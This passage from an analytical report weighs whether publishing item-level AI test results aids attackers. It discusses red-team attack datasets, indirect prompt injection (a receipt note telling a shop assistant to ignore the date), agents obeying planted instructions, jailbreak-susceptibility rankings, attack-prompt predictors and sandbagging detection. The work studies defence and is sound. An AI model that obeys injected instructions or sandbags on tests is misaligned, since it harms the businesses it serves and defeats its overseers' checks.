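Such a finding is more useful to a developer than a low average because it shows what needs repair. It is probably more useful to an attacker too, although neither paper discusses this. A fraudster who learns that the shop's assistant tends to approve any request that mentions a gift can simply mention one, whereas if he knew only that it reasons badly about dates, he would still have to construct a request that exploits the weakness.

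Batzner and colleagues used instance-level results to audit published scores. They ran three older models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and compared the results with the official ones item by item. Of the 42 comparisons, 39 matched. The other three all involved one test, in which the new run and the official run shared none of their 1,000 examples. A software library had changed the order of the dataset's rows, so the same sampling procedure picked different examples.

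In the official records, the model Pythia-6.9B scored zero on another test because its recorded answers were blank. The model had produced answers, but each began with a line break, which the testing software treated as the end of the answer. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it scored low but above zero. A predictor trained on the official records would have learned to predict a complete failure that the software had caused.

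Test settings can affect a score as much as the model does. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another. A weakness in a results file may therefore partly reflect the test setup.

### Contamination, work and cost

The OpenEval paper answers two objections to releasing item-level data, one of which is that publishing more test items could worsen contamination. Contamination happens when a model trains on test questions, so its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. The paper argues that a standard public record helps developers recognise test questions and remove them from their training data, and helps outsiders check whether they did. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well its proposed safeguards, such as holding back some items, work in practice.

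Two official bodies put more weight on secrecy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from ten members, including the United States and the European Union, for independent testers, notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's July 2026 blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is more pessimistic about partial measures. It argues that only withholding a large share of a test reduces contamination substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

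The institute's argument seems stronger when a developer wants a high score. A public list of test questions helps developers who want to filter those questions out of their training data, but it also gives other developers more to train on.

Contamination could also affect misuse, although this too is an inference. If a developer trains the model behind the shop's assistant on the 5,000 published messages, the assistant may get those messages right but still fail on similar new ones. A fraudster who copied a message from the file would then fail, but one who changed the details might succeed. Staff who tested the assistant on the old file would see no problem.

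The second objection is that a release takes extra work. The paper points out that evaluators already have the responses, so a release requires no new testing. They mainly have to convert, check and upload the data. Pooling results from many groups is a bigger job and needs lasting funds and coordination.

Testing costs also give a rough idea of how much money a release saves an attacker. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of repeating about 230,000 evaluations, each of one model on one benchmark, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark. The total ranged from about $4,000 with a very cheap model to $368,000 with an expensive one and a second model to grade the answers. At those rates, somebody interested in one model could repeat a public test for between 2 cents and $1.60.

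Agents cost more to test because they take many steps on each task. The six results that Batzner and colleagues list for CocoaBench, a benchmark for agents, cost between $111 and $342 each, which is still little for a criminal gang. So for public tests of widely available models, releasing the results adds little to what an attacker could find out alone. Releasing the shop's private file would add more, because an outsider could send the assistant messages but would have neither the shop's 5,000 messages nor its judgement of the right answer to each.

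### Whether the case for openness considers attackers

Like the OpenEval paper, the two other works that promote instance-level reporting do not address misuse by attackers. Burnell and colleagues allow exceptions for privacy and practical constraints, but treat researchers' fear that flaws will be exposed as an obstacle to openness rather than a security concern. Batzner and colleagues provide rules for handling duplicate, mistaken and disputed records but not dangerous ones.

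This omission is not evidence that the risk is small. It may have occurred because the most common benchmarks in Every Eval Ever test things like science, mathematics and following instructions, where few errors would help an attacker.

The Canadian institute recommends openness by default but treats records of attacks differently from ordinary results. It argues that publishing jailbreak tests in full would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the tested models. It therefore advises evaluators to describe such tests in general terms and withhold from the public any details that could help someone misuse a system. The institute bases this advice on its judgement of the risk and offers no measurement of how much such details help.

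### Records of attempted attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the AI developer Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make its models say harmful things. Anthropic then released a dataset of 38,961 attempts.

Each record contains the conversation, the type and size of the model, the worker's short description of the plan, and the worker's rating of its success from 0 to 4. It also includes an automatic score for how harmful the model's replies were. The records resemble ordinary test results, except that the input is an attack and a high rating means the safeguards failed. Workers reported success about 35% of the time. Someone could train an assessor on these records to predict which attacks will work, or sort them by topic into a rough difficulty map. Ganguli and colleagues did some of this sorting and found that attempts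 to get advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language.

The records have several weaknesses as training data. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attempts, and some of them reused one template many times. Each conversation involved a single model, so there are no results for different models on the same items, which are needed to compute item difficulty or discrimination. The dataset also lacks role-play attacks, which Anthropic's staff found they could use to get harmful replies.

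Ganguli and colleagues list reasons for and against publishing. In favor, they wanted to encourage a norm of sharing what red teams learn, and they expected others to use the data to build safety classifiers and automate the search for flaws. An earlier public dataset of about 5,000 conversations had proved useful. They also thought few groups could afford to collect such data, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000 and the full cost was at least ten times that.

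However, they recognised that people could use the data to train harmful models, and that the records might expose unknown weaknesses in deployed systems to malicious actors. They also worried about bad publicity, offensive content and personal information. They asked academics and representatives of three AI companies, who generally favoured release, and concluded that the benefits to research outweighed the potential harm. They didn't estimate either, and they regretted deciding "in a vacuum", without a neutral forum to discuss the release.

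Attackers also save money when the data is free, but they need only a few attacks that work. A developer training a classifier needs thousands of examples, so the saving is probably worth more to the developer.

Ganguli and colleagues document their own defensive use of the attacks they collected. At each turn, workers had seen two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices, from attacks on its largest model, to train a second model that scores replies for harm. In one defence, the system wrote 16 replies and kept the two that scored as least harmful. Models with this defence were the hardest to attack at every size, although often because they gave evasive answers. This is good evidence that collecting attacks helps defenders, but not that publishing them does, because Anthropic already had the data.

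GPT-4chan, a language model that an independent researcher trained on posts from a notoriously offensive internet forum and put online in June 2022, is cited as an example of misuse. It shows how easily someone can turn public data into a harmful model. But the data didn't come from a red team, and building the model didn't require breaking another system's safeguards.

Ganguli and colleagues didn't measure whether their release sped up attacks, and none of the papers promoting instance-level reporting measured this for ordinary results. A study would have to compare attacks on similar systems before and after a release, and separate the effect of the data from everything else attackers learned in the meantime.

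## Whether ordinary errors point to exploitable failures

The first premise of the argument for withholding is that attackers can use the published failures. Most of these failures are ordinary errors, so the premise holds only if such an error is worth exploiting in itself or if a system's errors show where its safeguards are weak.

### Inability, broken safeguards and misplaced trust

An AI system can fail because it cannot do a task, as when the shop's assistant miscalculates a return deadline. Its safeguards can fail, so that it discloses another customer's address. It can also follow instructions it should not trust. For example, a customer might attach a document with a line telling the assistant to approve the refund, and the assistant might do so. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in material the system reads as part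 of its work.

Ordinary errors can be unrelated to exploitable failures. Suppose a homework chatbot often gets long multiplication wrong. Nobody gains from the wrong answers, and the chatbot doesn't need multiplication to refuse to help a poisoner. Its developer could fix the arithmetic and leave the chatbot just as easy to jailbreak. A model that predicts the chatbot's arithmetic errors would therefore be of no use to an attacker.

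Ordinary errors and exploitable failures can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a shop has a safeguard that lets its assistant pay refunds of up to $500 only if a photo of the receipt shows a purchase within the last 30 days. On 5 June a customer sends a receipt dated 3 May, 33 days earlier. The assistant reads the 3 as an 8, counts 28 days and pays. It only misread a digit, but the result is the same as if someone had got round the rule. The shop would lose the same money if the receipt carried a handwritten note telling the assistant to ignore the date and the assistant obeyed, but the cause would be misplaced trust. The two failures need different repairs. Better image reading would fix the misread digit but might make the assistant better at reading the note.

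Some harmful failures fit none of these descriptions. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that answer a harmless request correctly and then add something dangerous. In one example, a user asks how to free up disk space and gets a good answer, followed by a suggestion to run risky deletion commands. The victim is the honest user, so an outside attacker usually has little to gain.

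### Easy questions that leading models get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions.

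The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring problem.

An attacker could use these errors against a system that accepts pictures from strangers and pays out based on them. A customer who returned 11 of 12 glasses might get a refund for all 12 if the shop's assistant miscounted them in a photo. Systems that assess insurance claims, expense receipts or deliveries are vulnerable in the same way. An attacker would gain nothing from the same miscount in an app that describes holiday photos.

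In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, such as one altered condition in a well-known riddle. This could matter in a system that reviews contracts, where a supplier might change one term in a standard clause. Both uses are inferences, since Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools and did not test any system that handles money or contracts.

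An exploit has to be repeatable, and models differ in how repeatable their errors are. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was wrong on 31% of tries, but its chance of being wrong four times in a row on the same question averaged 16%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, was wrong on only 2.2% of tries, but its chance of four wrong answers in a row was 2.1%, so nearly all of its few errors were repeatable.

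Adapting a published error to a new situation is less dependable. Across the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six tries. If a fraudster rewrote a failed question as a refund claim, the assistant might well get it right. The exact wording or picture seems to matter a great deal. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and there were few errors on the other three.

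Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the questions and kept 432 private to stop developers from tailoring models to the test. Keeping them private probably does little to prevent fraud, because the published paper reports the fact most useful to a fraudster, which is that leading models miscount crowded pictures.

Defenders can use the same hint. Before the researchers removed the questions that people found harder, people did best on the visual questions and the models did worst. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The shop could therefore send photo claims to its staff instead of the assistant. Paying for more reasoning would help much less. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of families it got entirely right fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and symbol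 tasks, but by only 3.1 points in vision.

Some published errors can be exploited directly in a system that makes payments based on photos. In most chatbots, errors point to exploitable failures only if they also reveal weak safeguards.

### Whether less capable models are easier to attack

Ordinary errors may be a poor sign of weak safeguards, because models that make more of them don't seem to be consistently easier to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) compared attack success rates in a public competition with models' scores on GPQA Diamond. Higher-scoring models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Ability may matter more within one company's range. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against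 Haiku 4.5. Overall, a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its ability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyzed an earlier competition, also found little or no consistent relationship between ability and attack success.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models as agents on 40 computing tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and planted malicious instructions in the files and program output that the agents read. These instructions influenced the agents' actions in 19.6% of runs on average. Among the 16 models they compared, the correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28, so the scores account for about 8% of the variation in attack success.

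A system can do its job and fail at security in the same run. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 26.3%, so both must have happened in at least 20.6% of them. Nguyen and colleagues observe that GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the job. An assessor that predicted only whether the user's task would succeed would be right about those runs but give no warning of the attack.

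Models that took more steps on unattacked tasks tended to be easier to compromise, with a correlation of about 0.50 across models. But when the same model took more steps in one run than in another, attacks were no more likely to succeed. A log of ordinary agent tests might therefore help an attacker choose which model to attack, though not which task to target.

The evidence on refusals is similar. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety tests to find the underlying traits that explained the differences. One trait was strictness in refusing harmful requests. Another, which they called truthfulness, came mainly from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusals. The two traits had almost no correlation (0.01), so knowing that a model repeats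 myths would not help an attacker guess how readily it refuses. The label "truthfulness" is loose, since one of the two tests behind it concerns harmful requests, and the researchers warn that their names for the traits are only summaries.

These comparisons use overall scores, which could hide a link between a particular weakness and a particular safeguard, as with the misread receipt. The ADeLe demand levels predict ordinary errors fairly well and might reveal such links, but no known study has tested them on jailbreaks.

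### Predicting which models are easy to jailbreak

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, May 2026) found a stronger connection, though it used the content of models' answers and not whether they were right. The study collected responses from 82 models from 24 providers to 2,622 test prompts. Some 2,368 prompts were attempts to get harmful help in 11 areas, including fraud and hate speech. The other 254 were harmless but resembled the harmful ones in form or style.

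The method rests on the idea that models which answer alike probably also have similar weaknesses. The researchers compare embeddings of the responses, and the distance between two models i and k is

D = (1/√m) × ‖μ_i − μ_k‖

where m is the number of prompts and μ is the table of a model's embedded responses, with one row for each prompt. The double bars mean squaring every difference between the two tables, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose there are two prompts and each response becomes just two numbers. One model's rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and another's are (0, 1) and (0, 0). The tables differ in one place, by 1, so the distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A standard technique then turns all these distances into a map on which similar models lie close together. It normally has eight dimensions.

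To assess a new model, a tester sends it a few of the prompts, places it on the map and predicts its attack success rate from those of the models already tested. Helm and colleagues combined this prediction with the success rate among the few prompts just sent:

estimate = α × (rate among the prompts sent) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map)

With one prompt, the weight given to the direct test (α) averaged 0.17. If that prompt succeeded and the map predicted 30%, the estimate would be 0.17 × 100% + 0.83 × 30%, or about 42%. With 50 prompts, α averaged 0.84, so the estimate depended mostly on the direct test.

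The researchers then checked how well these estimates identified the most susceptible quarter of models. They repeatedly split the 79 models with complete data into 50 for building the predictor and 29 for testing it, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in a list of models ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk, precision is the share of models so far that belong to the most susceptible quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter found so far. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.25.

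The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, a fiftieth of the full test. Much of the 0.94 comes from the direct test, because the success rate on those 50 prompts alone scored about as well. The map helps most with very few prompts. With five, the map alone scored 0.67 and the direct test alone scored 0.59.

The main measure of success was crude, because it counted any response as a jailbreak if it had at least 10 characters and none of 30 refusal phrases. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one class of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by a keyword measure but only 2.7% by an AI judge with stricter instructions. When Helm and colleagues checked their own measure with an AI judge, the average success rate fell from 51% to 23%. But both measures ranked the models in much the same order (a correlation of 0.87), so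 the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

Responses to the harmless prompts predicted jailbreak rates about as well as responses to prompts from a typical harmful category. This is the best evidence so far that a model's behaviour without any attack can help predict how its safeguards perform under attack. But the harmless prompts looked like harmful ones, and nobody has shown that answers to science or mathematics questions would predict jailbreak rates as well.

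### What the ranking offers attackers and defenders

An attacker can use the method to learn which models are probably weak, but it doesn't provide a working attack. A criminal who wants help with scam messages and doesn't care which model provides it could use the ranking to choose one. The fraudster at the shop faces only one assistant, and knowing that it is in the weakest quarter wouldn't show him what to write.

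Knowing which model an assistant runs on may not help an attacker much. Helm and colleagues gave one small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different sets of standing instructions, such as a role to play or safety rules to follow. Attack success ranged from 22% to 80% across these sets. If instructions matter that much, an attacker can learn little from a published ranking of models about a shop's assistant that has its own instructions.

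An attacker could also estimate a model's jailbreak rate from its responses to harmless questions, which a developer watching for suspicious requests would find harder to notice. The attacker would also need other models' responses to the same questions and those models' jailbreak rates. Archives that publish full responses, such as OpenEval, could supply part of this data. Scores that only mark answers right or wrong would not help, because the method uses the text of the responses. This risk is an inference, and no known attacker has used the method.

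Helm and colleagues designed the map for defenders, who can use it to decide which models to test fully and which defence to reuse. The defence they studied puts one example of a harmful request and a refusal in front of every prompt. They chose the best of 220 such examples for each of 23 models, then tried those examples on other models. They compared taking the example from the nearest model on the map with taking it from a random model by the same provider.

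| Result | Keyword measure | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in attack success, example from nearest model | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Fall in attack success, example from same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
| Harmless requests answered without a defence | 73% | 68% |
| Harmless requests answered with a defence | 41% | 47% |

The map improved the choice by 4.1 points on the keyword measure but by less than one point according to the AI judge. Preparing defences for three well-chosen models achieved at least 93% of the benefit of preparing them for all 23, which could save a defender money. Even this may not require the map. On the 15 models that received every defence, using the single best example everywhere would have worked at least as well as choosing by similarity, though a defender would first have to find that example.

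A bigger problem is that models using the examples chosen for them stopped answering many harmless requests, as the last two rows of the table show. On new attacks, successful jailbreaks fell by about as much as answers to harmless requests, so the defence seems mainly to make a model refuse more of everything. The researchers recommend combining the map with defences that preserve usefulness, but they didn't test any.

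Their paper opens with the same asymmetry between attackers and defenders that Kapoor and colleagues describe for software flaws, but doesn't apply it to its own method. Its discussion covers only defenders' uses, and its appendices have no statement on misuse.

### Predicting which prompts will work

A forecast for individual prompts is more sensitive than a ranking of models because an attacker can use it to decide what to send. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict which of two attack prompts would be more successful. It was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the target, compared with 50% for guessing, and they used it to make their attacks succeed more often. The targets were older models, including GPT-4o-mini, and nobody has reported a similar result for the strongest current ones.

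Their predictor learned from thousands of attempted attacks, and ordinary test results might not be an adequate substitute. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) studied an older type of attack, in which tiny changes to an input make a model misjudge it. A model's uncertainty about an input is a natural sign that an ordinary error is likely, but it was a poor guide to whether an attack on that input would work. A detector trained to predict which inputs could be attacked did better, even for a model not used in its training. Records of attacks therefore deserve more caution than records of exam questions, and the Canadian institute's advice on sharing is already based on this view.

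Defenders also predict safety results item by item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted an item response model to each of the eight safety tests, in a version that lets the steepness a differ between items:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a test of refusals, θ is the model's strictness, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strict models from lenient ones, and P is the probability that the model refuses. The information one item gives about a model is a² × P × (1 − P), which for a given a is largest when P is one half. A tester can therefore keep choosing requests that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer. On several tests, about ten items chosen this way were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%.

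The same formula can detect some sandbagging by flagging models that fail items that are easy for their level but pass hard ones. When the researchers instructed models to act more cautiously on only some items, this check caught at least 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of honest models. When the models changed their behaviour on every item, it caught only 35%, but comparing their results with earlier ones caught most of these cases.

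The fitted numbers could help an attacker too, since a high b marks a request that most models answer. But the items are fixed questions from existing tests, and many are plain requests that don't try to get around a safeguard. An attacker who wanted a different kind of harmful help would still have to find a way to get it.

For a predictor, screening incoming prompts is harder than ranking attacks. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested detectors that read a model's internal activations and score how harmful a request is. On broad test data they were almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. Schwarz then paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it after an attack. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the detectors caught 94% to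 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

Training on such pairs restored the distinction for the three models Schwarz tried it on. A defender can therefore improve a screen with examples close to its own traffic, such as fraudulent and honest refund requests about the same product. But the defender would have to collect and label those examples before relying on the screen, whereas an attacker with a rough ranking of prompts can just try the highest-ranked ones first.

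## How much search a predictor saves attackers and defenders

The argument for withholding depends on two premises, that attackers would learn more from published material than from low-effort probing, and that they would gain more from the material than defenders would. Counting attempts is one way to test both premises.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A fraudster has 10,000 messages he could send to the shop's assistant, and 100 of them would get him a refund he isn't owed. If he picks messages at random, he needs about 100 attempts on average to succeed once.

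Suppose a published predictor flags 1,000 of the messages as risky, including 50 of the 100 failures. One in 20 flagged messages causes a failure, so the search falls to about 20 attempts. If the scores for failures and successes follow normal distributions with equal variance, this predictor has an AUROC of about 0.82, close to ADeLe's 0.81 on unseen tasks.

Suppose instead that the developer gets the predictor first and repairs those 50 failures. Only 50 of the 10,000 messages still work, so a fraudster without the predictor needs about 200 attempts to find one. A fraudster with the predictor would skip the flagged messages and need about 180 attempts among the other 9,000.

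| Average attempts for a first success | Without the predictor | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 100 | 20 |
| After repair of the 50 flagged failures | 200 | 180 |

Publishing the predictor saves the fraudster 80 attempts before the repair but only 20 after it. Even with the predictor, he is worse off after the repair than he was at the start, before anyone had a predictor.

These numbers depend on the repair working perfectly and creating no new flaws, and on attempts being independent, so that the fraudster learns nothing from a failed message about the next one. Perfect repair is the most important assumption. If the developer repairs only 25 of the 50, one flagged message in 40 still works, and the predictor cuts the search from 133 attempts to 40. The developer would have to repair at least 45 before the flagged messages were no more likely to work than the rest.

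### Finding one failure and finding most of them

A tester who checks the 1,000 messages flagged by the predictor finds 50 failures, compared with about 10 in 1,000 random messages. The fraudster gets the same fivefold gain per test, but can stop at one success, while the shop has to remove many failures before fraud becomes much harder.

The developer must remove 90 of the 100 failures to make an unaided fraudster's search ten times longer, from 100 attempts to 1,000. With the same normal distributions, this would take about 4,950 tests, starting with the riskiest messages. The first 50 failures take 1,000 tests and the next 40 take almost 4,000 more. Random testing would find 90 failures in about 9,000 tests, so the predictor reduces testing by a factor of less than two, compared with five for the first 50 failures. A fraudster with the predictor can improve on 20 attempts by starting with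 the riskiest messages. The top 100 contain about 14 failures, so finding one takes about seven attempts.

The shop is better off than this count suggests, because one repair can remove many failures. A single test might reveal that the assistant confuses exchange dates, and the developer could then fix the error for every message. The shop could also send all the flagged messages to its staff without testing any. If its real traffic resembled the list, staff would read a tenth of the messages and the shop would block half of the failures that day.

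### How much search predictors have saved in experiments

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much search a predictor saved on both kinds of task. They studied AI agents that controlled a simulated racing car, which could crash, and a simulated humanoid robot, which could fall. The finished robot agent fell only about once in 110,000 trials, so its own failures gave the predictor almost nothing to learn from. They trained the predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions instead.

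| Task | Random trials | Trials with the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding one failure are medians over five agents. The goal for the failure rates was an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues explain that a search can stop after one failure, while a good estimate requires samples from all the possible failures. A defender's job is closer to covering all the failures, and the predictor helped far less with that. The size of the gap may not carry over to language models, because both agents were simple and the predictor learned from training records that only a developer would have.

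Rerunning the situations in which earlier versions of the robot had failed typically produced a fall after about 10,000 trials, far fewer than random testing needed but far more than the predictor needed. For the car, none of the earlier failures recurred. A list of known failures can therefore lose its value as a system improves, while a predictor may still point to similar failures.

Gains have been smaller for language models. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, used other models' past results to predict which questions Gemini 2.5 Flash would get wrong. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, Gemini failed 46% to 48% of the selected questions, compared with 17% of random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it failed 28% to 30%, compared with 7%. The first failure came after three or four questions instead of nine to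 twelve.

Failure rates explain part of the difference from the robot. When a model fails 17% of questions, random search finds a failure about once every six questions, so even a perfect predictor can only be about six times faster. When a system fails once in 110,000 trials, random search takes about 110,000 trials on average to find a failure, so a predictor can save far more. A good predictor could therefore help an attacker most against systems that rarely fail, though those systems also provide the fewest failures to train it on.

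A predictor can save more tests in estimating how often a model fails than in finding failures, as it did for Huang and colleagues. They estimated average error rates to within one percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer tests than other methods needed. The errors were common, so the average didn't depend on finding rare ones. But a developer can't tell from an average what to repair. The failures they found with the predictor were also more alike than those from random testing, which is a problem for a tester who wants to cover every weakness but hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one.

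ProEval can also generate new test questions by having a language model write them from examples that the target is predicted to fail. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 21% to 31% of these questions, compared with 7% of those written without this guidance. On questions in the style of StrategyQA, it failed 26% to 40% with guidance and 30% without, so the gain was small or absent. This is a step towards the reversed assessor that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested, but the tests produced ordinary errors and did not involve attempts to get around a safeguard. ProEval's impact statement lists only benefits.

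Other results suggest that a predictor's value depends heavily on what it is used for. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing tests for 17 models that classify computer code, and the results varied substantially by task and model. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on its internal representations were more reliable for estimating accuracy. In driving and robotics tasks, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling.

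The methods that Asgari and colleagues tested need the model's output, so they save only the time experts spend checking answers. This mainly helps testers, because an attacker can often judge success without an expert. For example, a fraudster can see whether a refund arrived.

### Inputs that fail only some of the time

In the worked example, each message either always works or never does. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so a message that fails once may work on a later try.

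Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, present a model called SABER for this situation. Each harmful request has its own chance of success, θ, which stays the same on every try. Across requests, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A request with chance θ fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over all requests gives

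P(success within N tries) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which standard software can compute.

Suppose three shop assistants each approve 10% of fraudulent requests on the first try. With assistant A, every request has a 10% chance of approval. With B, the chances vary moderately between requests (α = 1, β = 9). With C, a few requests nearly always work and most almost never do (α = 0.1, β = 0.9). The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen request works at least once over repeated tries.

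| Assistant | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| B | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| C | 10% | 26% | 41% |

A fraudster can break A by repeating any request, and no predictor could help because all the requests are equally likely to work. Against C, repeating a bad request rarely succeeds, so a predictor that picked out the good ones would be valuable. B is in between. Even a request at the cut-off for the best 1% would have only about a 40% chance of working on each try.

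For large N, the share of requests that still haven't worked after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A tester can measure that share after n tries and multiply it by (n/N)^α to predict the share after N tries. If 20% of requests still haven't worked after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 0.2 × 0.1^0.3, or about 10%.

Feng and colleagues tested this with 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges of success. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points, partly because it predicted that a request with no successes in 100 tries would never work.

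The researchers also found that the best attack can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer that tests each request only once could therefore prepare for the wrong attack. In three cases, they forecast how many tries an attacker would need to reach a 95% success rate. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

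These forecasts apply only to the requests and attack method they were based on. More tries also give a judge more chances to misclassify a harmless reply as harmful, which could inflate the success rates. The other target, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model, and both targets are well behind today's best models.

A developer can use SABER to learn, with a tenth of the testing, whether a safeguard would survive a persistent attacker. An attacker can use it to estimate a budget or choose a method, but its forecast doesn't contain a working input. Publishing such a forecast is probably less risky than publishing a ranking of inputs, though this is an inference.

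### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that never occur in testing, using prompts that came close to causing one. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

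Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, which roughly indicates how dangerous the worst of n prompts will be. C and k come from the fit.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a chance of 1 in 10,000, or 10^(−4), and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, or 10^(−3). The tenfold increase in prompts shrank the exponent from −4 to −3, or by one quarter. The curve predicts the same proportional reduction for the next tenfold increase, to −2.25, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a chance of about 1 in 178. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast is about 1 in 49.

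Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this test, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it could falsely reassure a developer.

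The number of users also matters when no single prompt is very dangerous. If people send 10,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. A developer has to worry about that combined chance, whereas an attacker wants the single prompt most likely to produce a harmful response.

Attackers and defenders could both use these forecasts to allocate a search budget better. Researchers used them to choose between a cheap model that wrote many attack prompts and an expensive one that wrote fewer. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When one option uncovered over 100 times as much risk as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

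The method has not been tested on attackers who adapt to the model's replies or on changes in the kinds of prompts people send. The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which studies extreme resource use in 12 models, also finds that estimates of rare behaviour vary substantially with the prompts the researcher assumes. A low estimate for ordinary customers' prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model will rarely fail on prompts chosen by a fraudster.

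Developers of closed models have an advantage over outsiders in estimating how often rare failures occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate a harmful-output chance of about 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would usually produce no harmful outputs in 500 tries. The method instead samples from an altered, less safe version of the model, where harmful outputs are more common, and corrects the estimate for the difference. Creating that version requires the model's internal activations, which outsiders can't access for closed commercial models.

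### When saved attempts matter

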